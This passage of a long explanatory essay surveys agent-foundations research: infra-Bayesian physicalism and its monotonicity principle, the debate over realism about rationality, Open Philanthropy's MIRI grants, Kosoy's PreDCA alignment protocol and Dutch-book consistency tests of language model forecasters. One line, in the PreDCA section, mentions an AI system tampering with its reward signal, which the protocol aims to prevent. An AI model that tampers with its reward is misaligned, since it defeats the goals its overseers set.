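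An agent can now also try to avoid causing suffering through its own thinking. If it needs to know roughly how somebody would react to something painful, it can narrow down the answer with rules of thumb instead of running a full simulation of the person. Ogren warns that a strong aversion to such simulations could interfere with learning. He suggests the agent might have to disregard simulations it runs on a single trusted computer.

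Under the revision, a program still counts as running whenever the hypothesis is certain of its output, as the third row of the table shows. The agent also still needs Knightian uncertainty about outputs, because the conservative transform allows only contributions that the original allowed.

### What the revision gives up

The new transform keeps a version of the original's stability under repetition. If $\Lambda$ is already a computationalist hypothesis, applying the conservative transform to it and dropping the physical states gives back $\Lambda$. So the transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those on which particular programs aren't running.

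But the original transform also guaranteed that a more informative hypothesis would never introduce new possibilities about what is running. Ogren shows that his transform breaks this guarantee. In the example of the lamp that is off whatever the output, the agent concludes that $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$. Adding that the output is 0 narrows the hypothesis, but the agent then concludes that $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$, which it had previously ruled out.

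Adding physical detail causes the same problem. Suppose a speck of dust on the lamp sits on the left if the output is 0 and on the right if it is 1. Under the new transform, a hypothesis that includes the dust implies that the program is running, while one that includes only the lamp implies that it isn't. The two hypotheses contradict each other, although both describe the lamp correctly. Under the original transform, only the more detailed hypothesis would have settled whether the program is running. Ogren acknowledges that starting from complete ignorance about computations and physics, his transform leads to confidence that the two are unconnected.

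Kosoy and Appel had expected this. In their 2021 list, they mentioned a "cheap way" to escape monotonicity by keeping only the maximal points, and warned that this would spoil both kinds of refinement and probably some of the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 definition essentially adds the swaps to that method. Kosoy's weaker condition made the method more attractive. It describes an acceptable hypothesis without mentioning maximal points, and is satisfied by exactly the beliefs that the new transform can produce.

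Kosoy still thinks the principle reflects something true about learning. An agent can find out that a program is running by seeing evidence of its output, but it can never be confident from experience that a program isn't running anywhere. This limits what anyone can prove about how well such an agent learns, whichever transform it uses.

Because the original theory was precise, Kosoy and Appel could trace the unwelcome conclusion to one property of one definition and work out what else would change if they removed it. A vague proposal that agents should care about computations would have implied nothing definite about death or extra worlds.

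The mathematics didn't settle whether to remove the principle. In 2021 they thought it more likely that humans fall short of the theory than that the theory was wrong, and no theorem contradicted them. The 2025 revision brought the definition into line with human preferences but gave up properties that had counted in the original's favour, so the two exact definitions have different strengths. A theory of learning for physicalist agents might decide between them. If learning needs the refinement properties, as Kosoy conjectured, the monotonicity principle will be harder to avoid than the 2025 revision suggests.

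## Whether these results support realism

The theorems about logical inductors and infra-Bayesian agents hold whether or not realism about rationality is true, so using them as evidence for realism takes a further argument. People in the debate also mean different things by denying realism. Filan pointed out in a review of the discussion that Shah took an "unreal" theory of rationality to be about as exact as the political theory of liberalism, while Demski took it to be about as exact as population genetics, which has equations and theorems. Someone who denies realism in Demski's sense can still expect a lot of good mathematics, so a new theorem doesn't count against that position.

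### Ngo and Demski on the limit

In a critical review of Ngo's original essay, Demski wrote that he suspected becoming a thorough anti-realist would barely change how important he thought MIRI's kind of research was. He also thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. Biologists study fitness without worrying much about how real it is, and Demski wants a counterpart to the theory of evolution that would explain what very different agents have in common. On this view, the formal results can be worth having even if realism is false.

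Ngo replied by distinguishing how something functions from what its nature is. Physicists, for example, knew how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that a current in a wire is a flow of electrons. He had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, and now thought it was studying the nature of intelligence. He still objected to the method, which he took to be the mathematical analysis of ever greater intelligence, as in AIXI, logical inductors and decision theory. Einstein succeeded with thought experiments about ever higher speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms with arbitrarily long lives or arbitrarily many children. He granted that Malthus's work on long-run population growth was a little like this.

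Demski partly agreed, since he also had doubts about perfect rationality. But he thought Ngo had put logical induction in the wrong group. He said its main contribution was to make rationality more bounded, because it treats rationality as "not an ideal you approach but rather directly about how you improve".

The theorems support Ngo on one point, since an inductor's limiting prices aren't a perfect state of mind that lesser reasoners fall short of. The criterion applies to a whole sequence of belief states, and a reasoner that held those prices from the first day would fail it. Ngo also feared that such limits might be incoherent, but this one isn't, because the price of every sentence provably converges.

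However, the criterion guarantees improvement only over an infinite number of days, so a million days of nonsense wouldn't violate it. In a discussion with Demski, another researcher wanted a theory of single, finite agents first, arguing that people could see that cats pursue goals long before they knew how cats evolved. Demski replied that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, but he admitted that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems. Infra-Bayesian learning theory is less open to this objection, because its regret bounds limit how far an agent can fall short over a given number of rounds.

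Demski also granted that logical induction needs a massive amount of computing power. He said the research starts with idealized rationality and tries to make it more realistic, though he called that description a bit fake. Ngo liked the point about boundedness but thought starting from the ideal was backwards, because if the ideal makes no sense, a cut-down version probably won't either. His example was AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. He acknowledged that he knew almost nothing about AIXI*tl* and hadn't yet argued the general point properly.

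Demski defended the starting point, arguing that gamblers and statisticians already find probability and expected value very useful, and that AIXI adds a way to measure simplicity. He agreed that AIXI*tl* was a poor way to make an ideal computable, comparing it to stuffing an uncomputable peg into a computable hole. He argued that logical induction became computable by solving new problems.

This seems a fair reply to Ngo's example. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the condition that a perfect Bayesian meets with one that a computable reasoner can meet, rather than truncating a perfect Bayesian. Ngo's doubt is stronger when applied to the remaining idealization, unlimited time. Physicists who ignore friction can usually work out how much difference it makes, but nobody has a comparable correction for logical inductors that would turn a theorem about infinitely many days into a useful estimate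 for day 1,000.

### What Ngo came to like about logical induction

Ngo's view later moved much closer to Demski's. In *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, he calls logical induction a major step towards a formal account of how science works. He also withdraws his earlier criticism that it was too focused on assigning probabilities to propositions.

The traders in logical induction changed Ngo's mind. A Bayesian hypothesis has to predict everything the reasoner observes, and only one hypothesis can be true. A trader can bet on just the few things it has information about, much as a scientific theory covers only some phenomena, and many traders can do well at once in different areas. New traders also keep joining the market, as new theories join a science. Ngo suggests reading a trader's wealth as something like a theory's degree of truth.

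He lists several ways in which the comparison falls short:

- **Old evidence.** A trader profits only from sentences that are still unsettled when it bets, whereas scientists give a new theory some credit for explaining known facts. Solomonoff's prior can give full credit for these, because each extra bit that a hypothesis uses to smuggle in the known answers halves its starting weight. Scientists can't measure complexity that precisely, so they discount such explanations without ignoring them.
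- **Trading without a model.** Some traders profit from inconsistent prices and have no view about what is true.
- **Revision.** A theory with one mistake can keep most of its credit after somebody corrects the mistake. In the market, a corrected trader is simply another trader. Ngo wonders whether traders could invest in one another.
- **Wealth is divisible.** If a good theory with \$100 splits into ten slightly different versions with \$10 each, every version is about as true as the original but has a tenth of the wealth. Traders that bet against the consensus may also grow richer than others that are right more often.

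A commenter objected that the traders' starting wealth is arbitrary, because the algorithm works with any listing of the traders. He thought the agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* suited Ngo's purpose better. Their auction stops running hypotheses that have gone broke, while a logical inductor has to keep computing every trader it has admitted.

Ngo's endorsement gives realism some support. He admires the process by which the market improves its beliefs, although most of his complaints are about that process too. An exact criterion that already resembles science in several respects is some evidence that a more complete theory exists, but weaker evidence that the missing parts will be equally simple.

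### Kosoy's argument from the levels of science

Kosoy's case for realism is based on a general argument about when to expect a subject to have a simple theory, not on any particular theorem. She notes that fundamental physics has the simplest theories and that theories get messier from chemistry to biology to economics. She attributes this pattern to how much information it takes to specify each subject. A general theory of planets can be simpler than a description of the Earth, because describing the Earth also requires picking it out from all the other planets. Similarly, we expect fairly simple physics to determine which coastlines are possible, but we don't expect a short equation for the coastline of Africa.

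According to Kosoy, rationality has levels of its own. The most basic is a general theory of how to form correct beliefs and make good decisions. She considers this even more fundamental than physics, since people use such principles to find the right physics. Solomonoff's prior and AIXI belong at this level, as do some limits on computation. Requiring programs to run in polynomial time is natural here because the requirement hardly depends on the type of computer, while a limit of exactly $n^3$ steps does depend on the type of computer and so belongs one level up. Particular hardware, sensors, goals and surroundings add further levels, each messier than the last.

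This answers one of Ngo's main reasons for doubt, that human brains and neural networks are messy. A brain is one arbitrary example among all possible minds, so it can be complicated even if the theory of minds in general is simple. Ngo also observed that most human reasoning consists of vague associations that nobody can formalize. Kosoy replied that a learning process can follow exact mathematics without containing any description of that mathematics.

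Logical induction fits her picture quite well. Its criterion is defined using polynomial-time traders, without reference to hardware, and an arbitrary order of traders comes in only when a particular algorithm is specified. But a lot, including everything the reasoner believes on any given day, depends on the messier levels.

The weak step in Kosoy's argument is the claim that a fundamental subject must be simple. Ngo accepted that intelligence allows us to understand physics but denied that this makes intelligence simple. Mathematics allows us to analyse noughts and crosses but is much more complex than the game. Kosoy thinks Occam's razor should lead us to expect her conclusion, but concedes that she can't prove that an abstract theory of intelligence is possible without producing one. Her argument therefore gives a starting presumption for realism, and further support has to come from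 the formal results.

Another commenter accepted Kosoy's distinction between particular minds and minds in general, but pointed out that solutions to simple problems can also be messy and that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". For example, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps with the schoolbook method, about $n^{2.8}$ with a more complicated one, and about $n^{2.4}$ with far more complicated ones. For $n = 1{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps.

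Kosoy answered that anyone who only wants a polynomial-time method already has a simple one. Intelligence might likewise have a fairly simple and effective algorithm, or it might have an endless series of better and more complex ones that are very hard to find. In either case, she expects there to be a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on a program's length and computing power. The commenter wasn't fully persuaded, since machine learning can produce programs that work well but are hard to prove anything about. Kosoy replied that learning theory can guarantee how well a training method generalizes, and that deep learning may be poorly understood only because it is young.

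Kosoy and Ngo can both cite logical induction as support. The criterion takes a few lines to state and has many consequences, as Kosoy would predict. The only known algorithm for the full criterion is also easy to describe, but it works by running every efficient program, and a practical version might have to be far more complicated. Ngo's dismissal of AIXI as brute force applies equally to this algorithm, but not to the criterion, because the theorems follow directly from the criterion and would also hold for a cleverer algorithm that satisfied it.

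So the existing results favour realism about standards of good reasoning, but give little support to the idea that there is a simple method of reasoning well. Ngo accepted something similar in the original debate. He counted computational learning theory, the mathematics of what programs can learn from data, as evidence for realism, but questioned how useful it would be.

### Unplanned benefits of physicalism

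Ogren's argument for infra-Bayesian physicalism appeals to benefits that it wasn't designed to have. The main motive for the theory was to stop agents taking seriously the idea that physics changes when their camera goes black. Ogren lists six other problems that the theory also addresses:

- How can an agent care about things it doesn't observe?
- What would it mean for two agents to want the same outcome?
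- How can an agent treat its own hardware as part of the world?
- How should it decide when other things in the world depend on its program?
- How can it use its own existence as evidence?
- How can it take account of harm to people it simulates in the course of its own thinking?

An arbitrary solution to the original problem would be unlikely to help with all of these. Ogren therefore takes the benefits as evidence that the theory is getting at a "deeper truth" and speculates that advanced AI systems may come to behave like physicalist agents.

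This is a reasonable form of argument, and scientists often trust a theory more when it explains things its inventors weren't thinking about. Its strength depends on how many of the successes are independent. Suppose an arbitrary theory would have a one in four chance of dealing with each of the six problems. If the successes were independent, the chance of dealing with all six would be 1 in 4,096. If they all followed from three design choices, each with a one in four chance of turning out well, the chance would be 1 in 64.

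The benefits have about three separate sources. Defining losses on computations accounts for the benefits that concern unobserved things, shared goals and simulated people. Describing the universe without a special place for the agent accounts for two more, the treatment of the agent's hardware and of its existence, but these are hardly surprising because the theory was meant to remove that special place. The remaining benefit, in decision theory, comes partly from the infra-Bayesian theory of 2020, which already dealt with Newcomb's problem.

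Ogren helped to develop the theory, and some items on the list are successes only for people who accept its assumptions. People who think the number of copies of a person matters, for example, won't agree that the theory deals correctly with an agent's own existence. Giving two agents losses of the same kind makes it easy to define when they want the same thing, but only if both are physicalists. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel's favoured response to the monotonicity principle was that humans aren't perfect physicalists. If that is right, the definition doesn't directly cover an AI system and its human user.

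The benefit for simulated people arrived only with the 2025 revision, because the monotonicity principle had ruled it out.

The monotonicity principle was also an unplanned consequence, and a fair count would include it along with the benefits. Garrabrant and colleagues' list of seventeen properties is a better model in this respect because it includes some that their algorithm lacks, although they too drew up the list themselves. Physicalism's most convincing unplanned success may be its recovery of the usual quantum probabilities, which Ogren doesn't list and which Kosoy hadn't been sure would work.

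### Two criteria, one ideal?

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism set different standards for a good reasoner, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to find one ideal of rationality.

Kosoy has doubted since at least 2019 that agents should be based on logic. In an exchange with Demski that year, she argued that theorists should first specify what an agent must achieve, usually as a regret bound, and leave open how it works inside. On this view, including prediction is justified because there are natural models in which predicting well leads to acting well. She hadn't seen a comparable case for proving theorems, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong.

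Her alternative was to connect a learning agent to a computer. Suppose the agent learns from a few observations that part of its world behaves like a short program. The program takes an hour to run, so its predictions come too late to use. A much longer program gives the same outputs in a second, but the agent would need an enormous number of observations to discover it from the world directly. The agent can run both programs when it is idle, learn the mathematical fact that they agree by experiment rather than by logic, and then use the fast one.

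She made a similar suggestion for games in which two programs can read each other's code, where Demski's field often uses proofs. The programs would run side by side, with a small chance at every step that time runs out and their current answers become final. Each can start with "cooperate", simulate the other, and then copy the other's current answer. If time is unlikely to run out soon, neither gains by switching to another strategy. This strategy is tit-for-tat, which is familiar from repeated games, though here the programs play only once.

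Demski replied that he and Kosoy wanted different things from a theory. She had a fairly settled idea of regret and looked for agents that keep it low, while he looked for a criterion that captured abilities people clearly have, such as making a rough guess at whether an unproved statement of arithmetic is true. He said logical induction had greatly improved his understanding of how mathematicians form conjectures, and he thought that mattered for a theory of intelligence even if it never improved a regret bound. He admitted that people can't be forming conjectures the way the algorithm does.

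The theories partly answer different questions, which makes them less like rivals. But they conflict over how to represent ignorance about a program's output, because infra-Bayesian physicalism can't use the single price that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence.

Two theories could also support realism by agreeing. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others gave very different definitions of computation, and all turned out to describe the same functions. This convinced most logicians that they had found something that didn't depend on anyone's choice of definition. There is no such equivalence between logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

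They do share an important feature, as a commenter on *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* noted: both allow a hypothesis to make no predictions about most of the world. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and scientists don't consider this a flaw. The agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also learn from partial hypotheses. But these are not independent discoveries of the idea. Demski worked on one of the theories and close to another, and Kosoy has said that logical induction influenced her own move from strict Bayesianism towards incomplete models, though she didn't think the logic was the important part. Kosoy is a critic of logical induction who kept this idea and discarded the rest, which is modest evidence that the idea matters.

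Both theories also undermine a claim that Ngo originally associated with realism, that any given evidence justifies one objectively right degree of confidence. Logical inductors can disagree with one another, and an infra-Bayesian agent may have no single degree of confidence. Demski was content with this, and thought the logical induction criterion described a space of rational ways to change one's mind. He thought theorists can argue for a constraint on that space by finding a trader that profits when a reasoner breaks it. This is still an exact theory of rationality, but it doesn't single out a perfect reasoner.

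### Describing agents without positing one ideal

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez treats this freedom as an advantage in a research sequence that began in September 2026, with Ngo as mentor. The sequence starts from logical induction and aims to describe embedded agents as they are. On this approach, something like the criterion sets a level of intelligence, and there should be many ways to reach it. The proposal to treat the order of the traders as an agent's preferences is part of this project. Vazquez Nuñez hopes to explain how agents can have a stable character without becoming much worse at prediction.

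The project's other direction builds on the inductor's ability to reason about itself. An outside observer can often treat an AI system as a simple control system, but someone who has to deal with it must consider how it models them, how it models their model of it, and so on. Game theory studies such situations, but it takes the players' possible actions and payoffs as given. Vazquez Nuñez wants to derive both from the agents' beliefs, starting from the idea that actions are self-fulfilling beliefs. The theory would also have to explain why agents think of themselves as choosing.

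One possible answer is that an agent experiences choice because it doesn't yet know where its own thinking will lead. But an inductor's beliefs settle over time, so this uncertainty fades. Vazquez Nuñez accepts the uncomfortable implication that inductors would lose their agency as they approached their limiting rationality. Ngo has suggested looking instead to the probabilistic logic of 2013, in which a reasoner is always infinitesimally uncertain about its own probabilities. The proof that such reasoners exist also allows many solutions, which might leave room for choice.

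The opening instalment sets out these aims but doesn't yet prove anything. If its tentative account of choice is right, the limit of perfect rationality is the only case in which a logical inductor would have no choices left to describe. That would make Ngo's original doubt about studying agents in the limit more precise than he did.

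## Whether anything practical can be built on them

Rohin Shah accepts that researchers can learn more about ideal agents, but he doubts that this knowledge will ever help with the AI systems people build, because he thinks a theory has to be very precise before engineers can build much on it.

### Layers and error bars

Engineers build complicated things in layers. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't think about the machine code that does the addition, and nobody could write a search engine while thinking about individual logic gates. This works only if each layer behaves almost exactly as the layer above requires. Suppose each layer depends on ten properties of the layer below, and the properties hold or fail independently. Three layers have a 74 per cent chance of working together if each property holds with a probability of 99 per cent, but a 4 per cent chance if that probability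 is 90 per cent.

Shah's argument has three steps:

1. People can build several layers on a theory only if its predictions are extremely precise.
2. Theories of embedded rationality will not be that precise.
3. Real AI systems are at least two layers above these theories. A theory would first have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce safe advanced AI.

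Filan objected that people successfully build on imprecise theories. Business schools teach rough theories of management, and advice based on them seems to make companies more productive. The founders of the United States used the theory of liberalism to design a government. Shah replied that these cases are only one layer up, because people applied the theory directly to what they were building. For the same reason, he is hopeful about rough conceptual work on machine learning safety, which is directly about existing systems.

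*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) turns Shah's distinction into a definition by calling a theory precise if it can scale to two or more levels of abstraction. This makes the first step true by definition, so the dispute is about the second step.

Filan's main reply was that a theory doesn't have to be exact if it comes with error bars. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for a certain number of failures. Likewise, a model of a market can still work if some buyers are irrational, provided their mistakes are unrelated to each other.

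Filan also counted the layers for a decision theory based on logical induction. The decision theory is one layer above logical induction, and a theory of how several agents using it behave together is a second. The layers below are the machine learning algorithm needed to implement the inductor, the numerical software that algorithm depends on, and the hardware. Filan thought the lower layers were mostly unproblematic, but he made an exception for machine learning because deep learning lacks a good theory.

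Shah answered that he was worried about the machine learning layer. He also doubted that a theory of embedded rationality would have error bars narrow enough to be useful, since theories of how deep learning generalizes mostly don't.

The results so far support Shah's view of logical induction. The criterion sets no limit on an inductor's errors on any given day, so a designer doesn't know how much error to allow for. The five-and-ten problem shows a failure in the first layer built on an inductor, where an agent can still take the \$5 forever even though the inductor satisfies the criterion. Filan's reply works better for infra-Bayesian decision theory, because a regret bound is a kind of error bar. However, the bound holds only if the real environment fits one of the agent's models.

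Demski suggested another way to become confident in a system, based on computer security. Security experts rarely have an exact model of their attackers, so they look for an argument that a system is secure which depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that it is hard even to state such assumptions using an imprecise theory a layer or more below that system.

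### The comparison with complexity theory

Kosoy compares the role of a theory of intelligence in AI engineering to that of complexity theory in algorithm design. She doesn't expect such a theory to predict exactly what a given AI system will do. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. This gives programmers useful hints, though not the best practical method. If a problem takes about $2^n$ steps for an input of size $n$, a computer can solve it for $n = 30$, which takes about a billion steps, but not for $n = 100$, so the programmer knows to look for special cases. Kosoy thinks a theory of alignment could help AI safety in the way complexity theory helps cryptography, by establishing which guarantees are possible and under what assumptions.

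She also argues that the level of theory an engineer needs depends on the danger. Someone worried about an aircraft breaking apart needs mechanics, and someone worried about lightning needs electromagnetism. In her view, the risk from AI arises because optimizing hard for an imperfect measure of what you want tends to produce something you don't want. This is true whatever the hardware or software, so she thinks understanding the risk requires a general theory.

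Logical induction already provides some hints about what not to build, such as a reasoner with a computable deadline for recognizing every theorem. Hints about what to build would require real systems to resemble logical inductors. One sceptic complained that studying decision theories while ignoring how much computation they need is like designing a vehicle while ignoring drag. A researcher who worked on decision theory with inductors replied that inductors are at least computable, and expected practical systems to come "close enough" for many of the results to apply to them. But nobody has shown that a language model is close to satisfying the logical induction criterion, and the criterion doesn't provide a way to measure closeness over a finite period.

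### Dewey and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a \$500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the funder's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's theoretical papers. Some reviewers found individual results novel and impressive, but the reviews left Open Philanthropy with the impression that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work.

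In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which includes research on logical uncertainty and decision theory. He gave a 20 per cent probability that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment research took place. When he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to about 10 per cent.

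Dewey gave several reasons for doubt:

- He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI was his main example of a theory without such uses, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work.
- Applying an ideal theory to a practical system would require approximations, which might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.
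- Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work.
- Training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising.

He took the lack of enthusiasm as only partial evidence, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory and he still thought it was good philosophy. Much of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems are still neural networks, which weakens that reason for hope.

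Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon was a better precedent. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. That choice seemed minor but still causes security flaws.

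A later paper offers a possible precedent of the kind Dewey was looking for. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) uses Solomonoff's theory to motivate a way of choosing the worked examples that a language model sees before it attempts a task. The method picks examples where the model is least confident of the right answer. In text classification tests, this worked significantly better than picking examples where the model was confident, especially for smaller models. The result shows that the theory can suggest a useful method. It doesn't show that the theory was needed to find it, because machine learning researchers had long selected training data by looking for uncertain cases, without using Solomonoff's theory.

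Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI later in 2017. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of \$3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One of the two main reasons was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy (2019) added about \$2.65 million over two years.

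The review is good evidence that logical induction is serious work, but weaker evidence that anyone can use it. The grant was a bet on a small chance of a large benefit. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a related argument by Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher. She thought MIRI's research was worth having in a varied portfolio because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

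### MIRI's own case for the research

MIRI's staff mostly defended the research without promising that engineers would build directly on it. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for this kind of work. The most modest is that it produces some useful insights. The others are that it will make researchers less confused about agency, that it will let them specify a safe agent exactly, and that it will let them predict what any agent will do. Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who made the argument about confusion, but none who made the argument about prediction.

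In 2018, Demski denied that there is "a true rationality out there in the world". He said he worked on the subject because he was still confused about it, and he thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while researchers remained so confused. In 2016, Yudkowsky had predicted that any technique people could use in a safe AI system would have a very simple core, and that the complicated parts of the theory wouldn't carry over. In 2021, MIRI's Rob Bensinger still described the aim as a deeper and less brittle understanding of intelligence.

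This defence avoids Shah's requirement for extreme precision, but it makes success difficult to measure. Logical induction cleared up some confusion, for instance about how a reasoner can have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, but it is much harder to tell whether that has made any AI system safer. Shah responded that an imprecise understanding would be welcome but still too many steps away from real systems.

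### Kosoy's alignment protocol

The most ambitious proposed use of infra-Bayesian physicalism is a method for making an AI system adopt its user's values. Kosoy first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The system would look for programs running in the universe whose choices affected whether the system came to exist. It would then identify the user among these "precursors", infer the user's goals, and pursue them.

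The proposal depends heavily on two parts of the theory. The bridge transform would determine which programs are running, and the measure of intelligence would help infer their goals, since a program's goals are roughly those it pursues most intelligently. An ordinary machine learning system has no equivalent of either part.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and called it a "hypothesized" protocol. Nobody has built it, even as a small demonstration. The theory's open problems also apply to it, including the choice of prior and the lack of a proof that physicalist agents can learn.

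Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, defended the proposal in the comments. He argued that it gives an AI system an "unhackable pointer to human values", because the goal refers to the user rather than to a reward signal that the system could tamper with. He saw it mainly as a proof of concept, showing that work on basic questions about agency can lead to new ideas for alignment. He thought other researchers were more likely to borrow parts of the agenda than anyone was to complete it.

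Inferring goals from a program is itself difficult. The agenda includes another measure of how strongly a program pursues a goal. Roughly, a program scores highly if it pursues a goal so well that only programs much longer than the goal's description could match it. A reader objected that a short program can search all possible plans for the best one. Such a program is extremely goal-directed but scores low because it is hardly longer than the description of its goal. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said that a realistic measure would also account for running time.

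Another reader found a mistake in a conjecture that a program's behaviour would essentially determine its goal. If someone never gambles, we can change how much they would value each result of gambling without changing anything they do, as long as gambling remains unattractive. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested possible repairs. Because the conjecture was stated exactly, a reader could find the error before anyone relied on it, but the exchange also shows that the proposal is far from usable.

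### Betting against language models

Researchers have had more practical success with bets against the probabilities that language models give. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a bettor can guarantee a profit by betting against both. Such bets can test forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten kinds of logical relation between questions. Their measure is the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a market that starts at the model's probabilities and adjusts its prices as the bettor trades. For a question $x$ and its negation, with forecasts $F(x)$ and $F(\neg x)$, the profit is

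$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\Big)$$

If a model gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 60 per cent chance of not happening, someone betting against it can make a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used that profit as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks.

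Consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across the models, the average profit on all ten checks had a correlation of 0.62 with forecasting error on questions from prediction markets, and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For checks on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71, but three of the ten checks had negative correlations on the news questions. Better models may also simply be better at both tasks.

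Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers until they agree. The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds of adjustment. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

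| Relation used for the adjustment | Failed negation checks | Failed conditional probability checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 88% | 0.185 |
| A question and its negation | 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Two wordings of a question | 44% | 95% | 0.175 |
| A forecast and its average over possible evidence | 53% | 87% | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation greatly improved results on the negation checks but made the forecasts less accurate. The other two adjustments improved accuracy slightly. A model can pass all three kinds of check by answering 50 per cent to everything.

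Paleka and colleagues cite Dutch book arguments and Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets as the background for these tests. They didn't derive the tests from logical induction, although the tests resemble an application of it. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues is related to the same Dutch book condition, so both projects draw on the same earlier idea. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, likewise start from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the Dutch book approach. They calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against models' forecasts of stock returns, and found that irrelevant details in a question could increase it tenfold. The success of this work supports the older theory of coherent probabilities, and would have been possible without logical induction.

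*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) has a more direct link, explicitly borrowing the idea of traders with limited abilities. A trader may bet on at most $k$ logically related claims at once, and a model passes if no such trader can guarantee a profit above some small amount $\varepsilon$. Limiting $k$ keeps the test manageable. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, but no known method checks all the claims together in polynomial time.

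Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary training can make a model exploitable. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The author who asserts it writes formally 80 per cent of the time, and the author who denies it 20 per cent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80 per cent when asked formally and 20 per cent when asked informally. A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 20 cents, sell it at 80 and keep the 60 cents, whether or not the claim is true. More data doesn't help, because the model already predicts the text correctly. Style is evidence about which author wrote the training text, but a style chosen by the user is not evidence about the claim.

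In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, traders could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training a model against such a trader reduced the profit from negation bets about a hundredfold. The improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern that wasn't in the training, although the theory predicted that it wouldn't extend to higher levels. Half of the first runs ended with the model giving uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy on the task.

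Dragonevskiy then removed the trader to see how much it contributed. The trader produced the improvement in consistency between different ways of asking a question, while the calibration term alone accounted for some of the improvement on negation. At 7 billion parameters, the model looked more consistent than it was because it was almost completely certain of most of its answers. The method also didn't stop models from making false claims.

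This is the clearest practical use of an idea from logical induction so far, but it uses little of the theory. The traders look for an immediate guaranteed profit on a few claims, as in a Dutch book, and the training doesn't rely on the theorems about convergence, self-trust or learning patterns before they are proved.

### Who can follow the mathematics

A common complaint about infra-Bayesianism is that few people can follow its mathematics. This limits how much anyone can build on it and how many outsiders can check it. AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm, which Dewey counted against MIRI's work, is weaker evidence against a theory that hardly any of them understand well enough to judge.

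When Kosoy published *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in 2023, David Matolcsi, who wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, said that such a summary had been "sorely missing". Kosoy has since released recordings of lectures she gave to trainee alignment researchers in 2024, and Gelb's introductions followed in 2025. Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* explains the aims of the research for relative beginners. These make the subject easier to learn, but a later commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reported that the agenda still had more open problems ready to work on than researchers able to tackle them.

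AI systems might do some of this work. One commenter on the agenda thought that people hoping to automate alignment research should consider what the automated researchers would work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. Another commenter preferred research that relied on automation over AIXI-style theory. A system that proves theorems could help with the missing regret bounds, but somebody would still have to decide whether the definitions are right, as the dispute over the monotonicity principle showed.
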